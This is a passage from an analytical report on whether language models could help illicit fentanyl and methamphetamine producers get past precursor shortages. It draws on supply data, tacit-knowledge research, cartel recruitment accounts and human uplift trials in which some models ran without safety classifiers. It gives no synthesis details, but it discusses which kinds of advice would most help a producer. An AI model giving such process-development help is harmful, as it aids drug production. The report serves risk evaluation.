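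The researchers rely on several kinds of evidence. The purity of fentanyl powder fell from about 25% in mid-2023 to 11% at the end of 2024, and seizures declined. Far more people began discussing a fentanyl "drought" on Reddit. Deaths and signs of supply also fell in Canada. Driscoll (2026) reports in *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* that Caulkins, one of the researchers, considers this parallel significant because the two countries had pursued very different drug policies. Unlike a change in American treatment programmes, a shortage of Chinese precursors could explain the fall in Canadian deaths.

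According to Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*, the researchers acknowledged that Reddit users do not represent everyone who takes fentanyl, and wrote that "we should not assume that the reductions will continue much longer". Filter, a magazine critical of the war on drugs, adds that lower purity does not necessarily mean fewer sales, because dealers may sell as many pills with less fentanyl in each. That would still fit a precursor shortage, since producers with less fentanyl would have a reason to dilute it.

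In *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) tested the argument by region. They divided the period into 15 months when measured purity rose from 12.8% to 25.8% and 12 months when it fell from 24.7% to 11.2%.

| Region | Change in monthly death rate while purity rose (July 2022 to September 2023) | Change while purity fell (October 2023 to September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
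| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Deaths rose only in the West during the first 15 months, but they should have risen in other regions too if purity determined the number of deaths. In the Midwest, nearly two-thirds of the total decline in deaths had happened by September 2023, while measured purity was still high, so something other than falling purity must have been reducing deaths there.

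Dasgupta and colleagues also show how easily two trends can appear related. Vangelov and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths. Consumer price inflation, which has no plausible direct effect on overdoses, had a correlation of 0.63 with deaths over the same period. Once the researchers removed shared trends, purity was significantly related to deaths only in the Northeast and Midwest, and only while both were falling.

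This objection is serious but has a weakness. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that the DEA's shift towards wholesale seizures makes the purity figures unreliable. If that change in sampling created much of the apparent rise in purity, there was no reason to expect deaths to rise, and the fact that they didn't is not evidence against a supply shock. The same problem makes the later fall in purity weaker evidence for a shock, so the figures are inconclusive either way. With only 12 or 15 months in each period, the regional models could also fail to detect a real effect.

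*Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*, an Illinois study, provides evidence that doesn't come from police seizures. It found that fentanyl concentrations fell in the urine of people entering treatment. This supports the idea that users were taking in less fentanyl, but it covers only one state and could reflect either a weaker supply or people choosing to use less.

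Estimates of how much reduced supply contributed to the fall in deaths vary widely. In Dasgupta and colleagues' national model, each additional percentage point of purity is associated with 0.026 more monthly deaths per 100,000 people. If that relationship were causal, which they do not claim, the 13.5-point fall in purity would account for about 0.35 monthly deaths per 100,000, between a third and a half of the decline in each region. Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, instead used fentanyl's share of all drug seizures. They associate its fall from 28.8% to 23.2% with only 9.2% of the fall in opioid deaths. However, their measure counts a seizure as fentanyl no matter how little it contains, so it would miss a shortage that producers handled by dilution.

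Many other explanations are possible. More people had access to treatment and to naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. Some users switched from injecting to smoking, and fewer young people were starting to use opioids. In some places dealers mixed fentanyl with sedatives, which may have led people to use less. A commentary from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, describes Burke and Jalal's argument that the pandemic had pushed deaths above their long-term trend and killed many of the people at greatest risk, leaving fewer to die later. The pandemic affected Canada too, which weakens the inference from the parallel between the countries.

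A supply shock probably contributed to the decline, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause, and the evidence for a link to Chinese precursors is even weaker. Dahlen and colleagues found that the decline began on the East Coast and moved west. This pattern is easier to explain by how long fentanyl had been in each region than by a shortage that hit every region at once.

### Scarce for whom?

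In 2024, during the supposed shortage, Reuters reported that its journalists had bought the chemicals and equipment needed to make fentanyl for about $3,600, and concluded that these materials were easy to obtain.

The two findings can both be true. A large producer needs regular deliveries of tonnes of precursors that don't attract attention, while a single small order is much easier to fill. If China restricted bulk exports but small parcels still got through, large producers would run short while an individual buyer might notice nothing. The purchase is therefore weak evidence against a supply shock, but good evidence that a small producer is not necessarily held back by money or access to chemicals.

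Nearly all the fentanyl in the United States has come from abroad, so something else must be limiting small-scale production. People may lack the practical skill or fear poisoning or arrest, and few may want to make a drug they can buy cheaply. The journalists did not make any fentanyl, so their purchase tested only the supply of materials and equipment.

### Recovery time and the value of information

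Recovery times have varied enormously, even among interventions that worked.

| Disruption | Drug | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Company closure, United States, 1995 | Methamphetamine | 4 months for price, about 18 months for other measures |
| Federal law, United States, 1989 | Cocaine | 1–2 years |
| Federal law, United States, 1989 | Heroin | 2–5 years |
| Company closure, Mexico, 2007 | Methamphetamine | partial by 2013, measured by American use |
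| Federal regulation, United States, 2006 | Cocaine | little or none after 5–8 years |

Giommoni and colleagues suggest that methamphetamine supply usually recovers fastest because producers can switch methods or precursors and relocate easily, whereas heroin and cocaine producers depend on crops and have fewer substitutes. If they are right, how long a shortage lasts depends partly on whether alternatives exist. Information about alternatives also matters, but only where they exist and producers don't already know about them.

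Some shortages ended without new chemical knowledge. After the cold-medicine laws reduced domestic output, American users bought Mexican methamphetamine instead. The Czech market turned to suppliers across the border. Mexican producers, by contrast, changed their synthesis route after their own government's restrictions, so better chemical information might have saved them some time.

Reuter and Caulkins point out that the benefit of a control depends on the total reduction over time, not the largest drop. The harm from a faster recovery should be measured the same way. Suppose a shortage halves output, which then climbs steadily back to normal over 18 months. Producers lose four and a half months' worth of normal output. If three of the 18 months came from learning a new route, even perfect information would save them only about three weeks' worth. But governments introduce new controls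 repeatedly, and a small gain after each one would accumulate.

Fentanyl may offer an early indication of whether language models help producers get around a shortage. Opioid deaths continued to fall in 2025, although producers could have used public chatbots throughout the decline. Driscoll reports that the decline had lasted longer than experts expected even though producers still had access to other chemicals and methods. If a precursor shortage caused the decline, language models did not end the shortage quickly. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how long the shortage would have lasted without them, and if other causes explain most of the decline, we can learn little about models from it.

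Future shortages will provide better tests, but a recovery in 12 months instead of 18 would still be well within the range of earlier recoveries. Researchers would also need to know how supply recovered, since a new supplier or more imports could shorten a shortage as much as a new synthesis route.

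## How producers acquire practical skill

A producer who changes synthesis routes in response to a shortage needs someone who can make the new route work. Instructions may not be enough, because some of the skill is tacit. The best-known study of how such skill spreads is about lasers.

### Why written instructions failed laser builders

In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the design in early 1970. The equipment was fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Yet Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody he had spoken to had built a working one from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded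 had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build it.

Collins later gave Physics Today an example of what the articles left out. The wire between two components had to be short. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen a heavy capacitor mounted on a frame close to the electrode, and they copied the arrangement. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy part on the bench, which made the wire too long, and the laser didn't work. The diagram correctly showed which parts were connected but didn't show how far apart they should be.

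Builders could also be wrong about which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely. Collins estimates that co-operation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

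Some of these failures happened because people withheld what they knew. Laboratories that saw each other as rivals answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing more, and one scientist said he had told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". In other cases, such as the wire, people had not realised that a detail was important. Collins also argues that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to state.

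A language model could help with a withheld detail if somebody else had published it. It might work out an overlooked detail from general theory, as a good physicist might have done with the wire. But if nobody can put a skill into words, a learner still has to pick it up through practice. Collins did not rule out learning from text. A later article gave unusually full instructions, with scale drawings and part numbers, and one American university that was trying to build a laser from it began by phoning the people who wrote it.

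### How far the comparison applies to drugs

Drug production may depend less on tacit knowledge than building these lasers did. The TEA laser was so new that even its developers did not fully understand it, and one told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how it worked. The main methods of making methamphetamine are decades old, so producers have had a long time to learn which details matter. A cook can also use or sell a poor product, whereas a laser either works or doesn't. However, Collins studied professional physicists in proper laboratories. If they could not rely on articles, an untrained cook with improvised equipment might do worse.

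When Puljević, Zahnow and colleagues published *Patterns of methamphetamine production among an international sample of methamphetamine ‘cooks’* (2020), they knew of only three earlier studies that had engaged directly with cooks, all American and each with fewer than 24 participants. They used the Global Drug Survey, an anonymous online survey, to find 125 people in 24 countries who said they had made methamphetamine. Of these, 51% had at least a high school certificate and 43% had a job, most commonly as labourers, though many held professional or managerial positions. Earlier studies had described cooks as mostly unemployed and poorly educated.

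*Looking through the door of meth labs* (2020), a University of Queensland survey of 125 people who said they had made methamphetamine, reports that almost half made it only for themselves and 6% made it only for sale. Small-scale production evidently does not require a chemistry degree. But the survey relied on volunteers, did not check what they had made, and did not establish how they had learned. It also does not measure how many others tried and failed, so it does not show how hard the work is for a beginner.

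Other interviews suggest how people could learn from one another. Researchers writing for Social Science Space (2012) visited American communities where a local cook made enough for a few friends or relatives, who gathered at the cook's home. One person told them, "You have to know someone." For *The times have changed, the dope has changed* (2019), Deitzer, Leban and Copes interviewed 40 women who had used a small-batch method that spread mainly in response to precursor laws. Some led the work, some cooked with a partner and others worked in a team. A beginner with a partner or team can watch, ask questions and gradually take on more of the work, which someone alone with instructions cannot do.

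Cooks often had high status in these groups. Iowa State University (2020) describes interviews with 33 former cooks, many from poor backgrounds with little education, who took pride in their work and enjoyed ranking above other users. Puljević and colleagues cite Jenkot's 2008 study of groups in Missouri, which is titled "Cooks are like Gods". This status could reflect a rare skill, or it could come from controlling everyone else's supply, even if many people could do the work. The Iowa State interviewees all lived in faith-based transitional facilities, so they may not be typical of cooks who avoided arrest or addiction.

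The clearest account of an apprenticeship is in the Reuters report *We bought everything needed to make 3 million worth of fentanyl* (Tamman, Gottesdiener and Eisenhammer, 2024). Reuters interviewed an independent Mexican producer who had left school at 12 and learned to make fentanyl as an apprentice in an illegal laboratory. He compared the job to making chicken soup. Reuters concluded that making fentanyl from the precursors its journalists had bought would take only modest laboratory skills and a basic grasp of chemistry.

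That cook's case shows that formal education isn't necessary, but he did have a teacher. A process can seem easy to someone who has repeated it many times under supervision, and his success doesn't show how many beginners could manage with written instructions. An apprentice also starts with materials, equipment and a method that already work. If something goes wrong, the likely cause is the apprentice's own mistake, and someone nearby has seen it before, whereas a novice working alone could have made a mistake at any point.

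Police and court files cover more serious producers but contain little about their training. *Clandestine Drug Laboratories in British Columbia* (Diplock, Kirkland and colleagues, 2005) reviewed the files on 33 laboratories that came to police attention over two years. Suspects resembled the province's cannabis growers in age and sex, but those with criminal records had an average of 13 convictions, compared with seven for the growers. More than half of the assembled laboratories could make over five kilograms at a time. These suspects look more like career criminals who took up chemistry than trained chemists, although convictions are a poor guide to what somebody knows.

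Making a drug and making it safely are also different skills. Fire was involved in a third of the operating laboratories in British Columbia. That figure overstates the usual danger, since fires draw police attention to laboratories, but a cook can clearly know enough to run a process without knowing enough to control its hazards.

### Mexican specialists in Europe

Lack of know-how seems to have held back Dutch producers who wanted to switch to methamphetamine. They had made MDMA and amphetamine on a large scale for years, but methamphetamine offered higher profits abroad. Andy Kraag, head of detectives at the Dutch National Police, said in 2020 that they already had the equipment, raw materials and distribution networks. "Only the Mexicans' recipes were missing," he said, according to NL Times' *Mexican cartels helping Dutch ecstasy producers switch to meth*.

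This was an unusual position for an organised group. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a group has a 0.9 chance of having good enough materials, the same chance for equipment, and a 0.3 chance of having the know-how (information and skill together) for the new drug. If these chances multiply, raising the last to 0.9 increases the group's chance of success from 24% to 73%. The organised group in the earlier example gained barely one percentage point from perfect information, because it already knew its process. An experienced group that starts making a new drug could therefore gain far more from outside advice than a novice or a group that keeps making the same drug.

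The Dutch groups got their advice by hiring people. Travère (2020), in *Breaking Bad in Europe*, an investigation for the journalism network Forbidden Stories, counted 19 Mexicans arrested in connection with Dutch and Belgian methamphetamine laboratories. In intercepted messages, someone in the Netherlands would write to a broker in Mexico, "I'm looking for a cook, do you know someone?" The broker arranged the cook's pay and travel, while the Dutch side supplied the premises, equipment and chemicals.

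If they were buying text, a language model might have supplied it. Kraag's word "recipes" suggests that they were, and so does one of the court cases. In 2019 police found three Mexicans in a laboratory built inside a ship at Moerdijk, and one of them admitted receiving instructions to cook through phone messages from Mexico. These may have been orders from a boss. If they were technical directions, an expert was guiding the work from a distance by text, much as a model would, but that expert knew a process that worked. The men on the ship were not beginners either, since the court found that they knew how to make high-quality methamphetamine.

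The groups might have hired people even if the method was easy to write down. A cook who keeps the method to himself can be hired out repeatedly, while a buyer who can copy a recipe pays for it only once. According to Travère, the Mexican cooks and brokers received a share of the profits, so like Collins's physicists, they had a reason not to tell customers everything. Their presence is therefore not proof that the work required tacit knowledge. A language model that could supply the method would remove the advantage they gained from keeping it secret.

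The specialists' abilities are better evidence for skill. Europol and DEA's *Complexities and conveniences in the international drug trade*, a joint analysis from December 2022, says they took part in particular stages of production and were important for their "unique knowledge" and their ability to make larger, more profitable crystals. Laurent Laniel, an analyst at the EU's drugs agency, told Forbidden Stories that they could get more of a potent product from the same amount of precursor. A Dutch police spokesperson compared the skill to cheesemaking, saying that the Japanese could learn to make cheese, but it wouldn't be a Leerdammer. These are gains in scale and quality. The Dutch groups might have made some methamphetamine without help, but less of it and of a kind that sold for less.

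The Moerdijk case also gives a rough idea of how long experienced people needed to start production at a new site. Police found a shopping list from December 2018 on the men's phones, along with pictures of powder from March and a video from April that showed more than 90 kg of the drug. If most of the four months between the list and the video went on building and testing the plant, perfect instructions would not have saved a group much of that time.

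Some of the imported workers may have been hired only as labour. One man arrested at a laboratory near The Hague said he had been a personal trainer in Mexico and had come for a construction job. Another, from a different site, said he had expected to pick fruit. Kraag did not believe the second story, and defendants have a reason to deny knowing about drugs. But the Netherlands Forensic Institute has observed that most people who do the work know nothing about chemistry, so it is plausible that some were telling the truth. Workers far from home, with no local friends and a debt to whoever brought them, might be easier to control than local ones. One defendant said the man who met him had used photographs of his family to threaten him. A gang that imports workers because they are easier to control would still have that reason if it had a language model.

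Police were still finding Mexicans in Dutch laboratories at the end of November 2020, 21 months after the arrests near The Hague. If the Dutch groups had lacked only written instructions, they should have needed Mexican help only once. Separate groups may each have hired their own specialists, so this is not conclusive, but it fits a need for skill or labour better than a need for a recipe, which people could have passed on. The evidence suggests that the groups bought a working method together with people who could run it well, and that for some jobs they also wanted workers they could control.

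EMCDDA and Europol's *EU Drug Market* (2022) attributes large-scale methamphetamine production in Europe to shared Dutch and Mexican expertise. It also notes that methamphetamine, amphetamine and MDMA production require much of the same knowledge, chemicals and equipment, which would have helped the Dutch groups learn quickly. Dutch police reported that the wholesale price of methamphetamine fell by almost 40% between 2019 and 2020. An easing of the skill shortage could have caused the drop, but so could the multi-tonne shipments arriving from Mexico.

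The two agencies recommended stopping the transfer of specialist knowledge, as well as controlling precursors. Chiu, Leclerc and Townsley (2011), in *Crime Script Analysis of Drug Manufacturing in Clandestine Laboratories*, had used 25 court cases to divide production into seven stages, and concluded instead that prevention should focus on location, chemicals and equipment. The recommendations are compatible. Equipment may be the better target even where knowledge is scarce, because police can't seize knowledge. But when only a few people have the knowledge and they have to cross a border, police have a chance to intercept them. Police would lose that chance if a producer could get the same help from a model.

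### Chemistry students in Mexico

Mexican fentanyl producers could make the drug from precursors imported from China, but those imports had become less reliable, so they tried to make the precursors themselves. In December 2024, The New York Times' *Mexican cartels lure chemistry students to make fentanyl* described the attempt, based on interviews with 13 people who worked for the Sinaloa cartel: seven cooks, three chemistry students, two senior operatives and a recruiter. All spoke anonymously, and their accounts matched what US Embassy officials had learned.

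When the cartel began mass-producing fentanyl about a decade earlier, the recruiter said, it had relied on uneducated cooks from the countryside, who could easily get recipes. Now it wanted people with chemical training to make the drug stronger and to produce precursors from scratch. One second-year student was offered $800 up front and $800 a month, twice the average pay of a chemist in a legal job in Mexico. Even so, the recruiter had found only three suitable students in months of searching. He said some candidates were lazy or not bright enough, and some talked too much.

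The recruiter and all three students said they had not yet managed to make a precursor. The second-year student worked with three classmates and three older men who had no training in chemistry. Their bosses provided materials and a goal, but "they don't tell you how to do it," he said. A first-year student described "starting from a blank page". The third student, who had dropped out of university, thought his group was close but needed to run many more tests.

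The students also feared explosions, poisoning and their employers. One said that the cartel could make people disappear if it disliked what they produced. Developing a process involves many failed experiments, and people who are afraid to report a failure may hide it or repeat it, a problem that better chemical advice would not solve.

These failures are limited evidence. Students in their first or second year have had little time to learn how to develop a process, and a few experienced industrial chemists might have succeeded. The cartel may have thought so too, since a leaked Mexican intelligence assessment from 2020 reported that the cartel appeared to be recruiting chemistry professors. Thirteen people from one cartel are also too few to represent the whole trade, and members might conceal a success. The recruiter said the students had helped make the fentanyl stronger, but one of them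 had tried to do so partly by mixing in other drugs, which requires no advance in synthesis.

The interviews took place nearly two years after public chatbots appeared, during what researchers think was a fentanyl supply shock. The article does not mention whether the students used a model. If they did, it had not been enough for them to succeed by then. Otherwise, their failure is a useful baseline for people with some training, a laboratory and a strong incentive, but no established method.

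### Following a process and developing one

These cases help explain why some people call drug production simple while others find it difficult. Experts told The New York Times that making fentanyl from imported precursors can be relatively straightforward because instructions are easy to find. James DeFrancesco, a former DEA forensic chemist, said making the precursors from scratch is much harder and requires a broader range of techniques and skills.

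| People | What they started with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl cook interviewed by Tamman and colleagues | A teacher and an established process | Became an independent producer |
| Mexican specialists at Moerdijk | Their own know-how, with a site in the Netherlands | More than 90 kg within about four months |
| Students interviewed by The New York Times | Some training and materials, but no method | No precursor by late 2024 |

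Following an established process with good materials takes modest skill, which a person can learn from someone who already does it. Replacing a missing precursor or developing a new process requires someone who can choose between methods, work out why an experiment failed and identify what they have made. Much of the disagreement over whether "anyone" can make a drug comes from treating these tasks as the same.

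The boundary between them can shift. If the Sinaloa students had succeeded with a method reliable enough to teach, the cartel could have passed it on to its ordinary cooks.

Following a process can also become harder without warning. Chemists found that two of the 14 chemicals delivered to the Reuters journalists were fakes. A cook who trusted the labels would have failed despite following the instructions correctly, and might have spent weeks looking for a mistake in his technique.

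### Could a language model replace the chemist?

A model might provide the help the students said they lacked. They had a laboratory, materials and money, but nobody to suggest a method or explain a failure. A capable model can search a large literature, compare approaches and interpret a description of what went wrong. The study in which o3 outperformed most experts at troubleshooting virology protocols suggests that some of this help can be given in text. Using a model would also avoid recruiting and paying someone who might quit after learning the group's secrets. This could save considerable time and money for a cartel that found only three suitable students in several months.

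Such advice might save laboratory time as well as planning time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each round of experiments takes two days of planning and twelve days of laboratory work. A model that did all the planning instantly would shorten the project by only a seventh. If its advice was good enough to halve the number of rounds, it would halve the project's length. The quality of the model's judgment therefore matters much more than its speed, and a question-and-answer test that measures only factual knowledge would miss most of the benefit.

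The main objection is that a chemist does more than give advice. Somebody still has to carry out the experiments, notice a small change in how a mixture looks and decide whether to stop. An experienced person may do this without being able to explain it. A model also depends on what the cook reports. Collins's laser builders would have struggled to describe their failures, because they could have sent an expert an accurate circuit diagram without thinking to mention the length of the wire. A model might have found the problem through good questions or a photograph of the bench, so this gap could narrow, but it would not disappear because some problems can't be seen without instruments.

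Analysis is a separate obstacle. After each attempt, a group developing a process needs to know what it has made, how pure it is and what else is present. A model could help interpret measurements, but only if the group has suitable equipment and someone who can prepare samples. Without measurements, its output would be a guess based on the cook's description. Even chemists at the Netherlands Forensic Institute run a process before stating its yield.

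Better chemistry advice might not solve the problem of trust. The cartel's recruiter wanted discretion as much as talent, and the Dutch groups relied on brokers to vouch for cooks they had never met. Using a model would reduce the number of people who know about an operation, but somebody would still have to handle the chemicals and the finished drug without stealing from the group or talking to police. A human chemist also shares the consequences of bad advice, which gives the group some reason to trust what the chemist says. The group has no such assurance with a model, and if it lacks its own chemist, it may be unable to tell a sound plan from a plausible mistake.

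On present evidence, a model seems more likely to reduce the number of trained chemists a group needs than to remove the need for them. One competent student with a good model might direct work that now takes several students, or supervise cooks who can follow instructions but not solve problems. The recruiter in Sinaloa could then accept candidates who were weaker at chemistry, though he would still need them to be discreet.

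## Trials of people working with and without language models

Researchers can test whether a model's advice makes up for missing training by giving the same task to people with and without a model. In these human uplift trials, the organisers recruit people with a given background, such as no laboratory experience, and randomly choose who gets a model. If participants could choose, the most motivated might pick the model, and their success would be mistaken for its effect. The control group can usually use the internet but not AI. The estimated uplift is the model group's success rate minus the control group's.

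Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, because there is no placebo for one, and that knowledge may affect how hard they try. Organisers can still hide the group assignments from the people who score the results. In a laboratory trial, for example, staff can shuffle the samples from both groups before anyone tests them. Careful organisers also register their main outcome in advance, so they cannot later pick whichever result looks most interesting.

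Smaller design choices can also affect a trial's results. Experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* said that people's performance with a model depends heavily on how much practice they have had with AI tools, so most favoured training participants first when a trial is meant to find the largest possible effect. Participants given several models can check one against another, but researchers then can't tell how much each model contributed. An interface that is hard to use makes every model look less useful.

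Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing people doing laboratory chemistry with and without language models. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the largest such trial in biology, mentions chemical synthesis as a practical skill the same method could test. The nearest evidence comes from biology trials and from some exercises that people completed on paper or on a computer.

### Planning exercises and computer tasks

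One early trial covered chemistry but tested only planning. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes teams of two who had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, with web search and a library of scientific papers. Experts who scored the plans found no significant uplift, either overall or in the chemical scenarios alone. Meta did not publish the scores or the number of teams, so readers cannot tell how large an effect the test could have missed. Llama 3 is also long out of date, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

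Later written tests found large gains. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes non-experts who wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus from its genetic material. Those with a model had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. A success rate of 10% in the internet group would imply 34% in the model group, and a rate of 50% would imply 82%. AISI does not give the actual percentages, so the gain in percentage points is unknown.

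Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed hours of work. The researchers came from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with models. The paper reports this as "4.16 times more accurate", but it labels the confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 as an odds ratio. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio too, because going from 5% to 17% multiplies accuracy by about 3.4 and the odds of a correct answer by about 3.9.

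The eight sets of problems provide less evidence than their number suggests. Ten people without a science background answered the questions in six of the sets, alternating between working with and without models rather than being randomly assigned. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds, and most did one coding or design task each.

On one design task, both groups did about equally well, scoring 0.53 with models and 0.58 without. The organisers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of what a model could add, since nobody had to search for the source. Other factors may also have affected the scores, because part of the instructions was accidentally missing and some models refused to help. If the explanation is right, models may also add little for drug producers who already have a working method, since they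 don't need to search for one either.

Models also made people more confident. Among participants who said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without. Confident mistakes are more serious in a laboratory than on a written test, because they can waste a week of work and a batch of materials.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

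*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full report of the Active Site trial, the best evidence on practical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on biology tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group with only the internet and 77 to a group that also had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group.

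The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions beyond safety training. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The main outcome was whether a participant finished all three core tasks, which together represent the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling pieces of DNA (cloning), and producing a harmless virus. A warm-up task tested whether participants could handle tiny volumes of liquid accurately, and a final task tested whether they could measure RNA.

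| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with models and five without finished the core tasks. The P value was 0.759, so if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the model group would occur by chance about three times in four.

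Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected far more. Their median forecasts were success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, excludes the 15-point gain they predicted. However, the interval for the ratio of success rates, 0.24 to 2.62, includes the 2.25-fold increase they predicted. So few people finished in either group that models could have doubled or halved the success rate without the trial detecting it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

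The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture. The 13.6-point gain narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059), but the difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%, P = 0.025). People with language models also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. These results call for some caution because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and excluding people who dropped out weakens the protection random assignment gives against bias.

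The researchers also split the last four tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the model group than of the group without models completed each step except the final step of cloning. From all the tasks combined, they estimate that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data. Even so, a modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely for these models and these users.

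A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had similarly suggestive results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes ten employees with no laboratory experience who spent three days trying to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished, and chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three and two of them, respectively. With only five people in each group, one person's luck changes a group's success rate by 20 percentage points. Experts also gave hints to anyone who got stuck, which probably helped the internet-only group and reduced the difference.

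The problems in the Los Alamos study are more informative than its totals. An earlier version of the study used a model with vision and speech, which repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The organisers saw fewer such errors with o1, but participants complained that reading its long answers slowed their work.

AISI also reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, and that those who consulted it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. Without a success rate for people who had no model, these findings do not show that the model helped. More determined people may both ask more questions and finish more experiments. In the Active Site trial, heavier use of models did not predict success at cell culture.

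### Why written and physical results disagree

On a written test, a novice can hand in the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so some participants would have done better by copying. Copying is not enough in a laboratory, where the person has to carry out the steps by hand, notice what happens and describe it well enough to get useful advice about the next step.

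Trials in office work fit this explanation. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) gave AI to a random subset of 673 German IT apprentices and found gains of 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues found that consultants with ChatGPT did better at unfamiliar data science problems, but saw no evidence that they could answer technical questions any better after losing access to it. People may retain more from practising a physical skill than from supervising a chatbot. Still, a cook who relied on a model might learn less from each batch than an apprentice would.

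Professional scientists seem to run into a similar gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Improving written tests won't close the gap by itself. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of whether models can plan DNA assembly, checks plans in a simulator, but according to the paper, no simulator captures every variation in materials, handling and growth.

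*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) shows that poor execution of good advice is at best a partial explanation for the novices' results in the Active Site trial. The study compared participants' conversations with the models against their laboratory notebooks, concentrating on cloning, where the model group had done slightly worse than the control group. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way of joining them, which can be done entirely on a computer.

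The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones. But many had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 had started with a correct plan and 41% had still succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12, or 32% of the model group instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. But it suggests that much of the failure came from the information, the one input the models were supposed to improve. We also can't conclude from the trial that good advice barely helps novices, because many of them didn't get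 good advice on this task.

Part of the problem was how people asked questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed much worse than newer ones on poorly written questions. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph can show a problem a beginner wouldn't know how to describe. Test questions, by contrast, are usually written by experts who know which details matter.

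The control group was also stronger in the laboratory than it might seem. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells from a mentor. Yet more than half of the people without models managed it. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Videos seem to teach some of what Collins's laser builders had to learn by visiting laboratories. Participants also had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, so they could learn from their own failures. Some of the benefit of using a model may therefore have been an early lead that the control group later made up.

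This last point may apply less to illegal drugs. If there are fewer good videos of drug synthesis than of cell culture, people without a model have less to learn from, and a model that explains technique could add more.

### The age of the models

The Active Site trial used the best models available in mid-2025 and added newer ones in its last weeks. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the laboratory work ended. They warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case. By December 2026, most of the models they tested were about a year and a half old. The Los Alamos pilot used an even older model.

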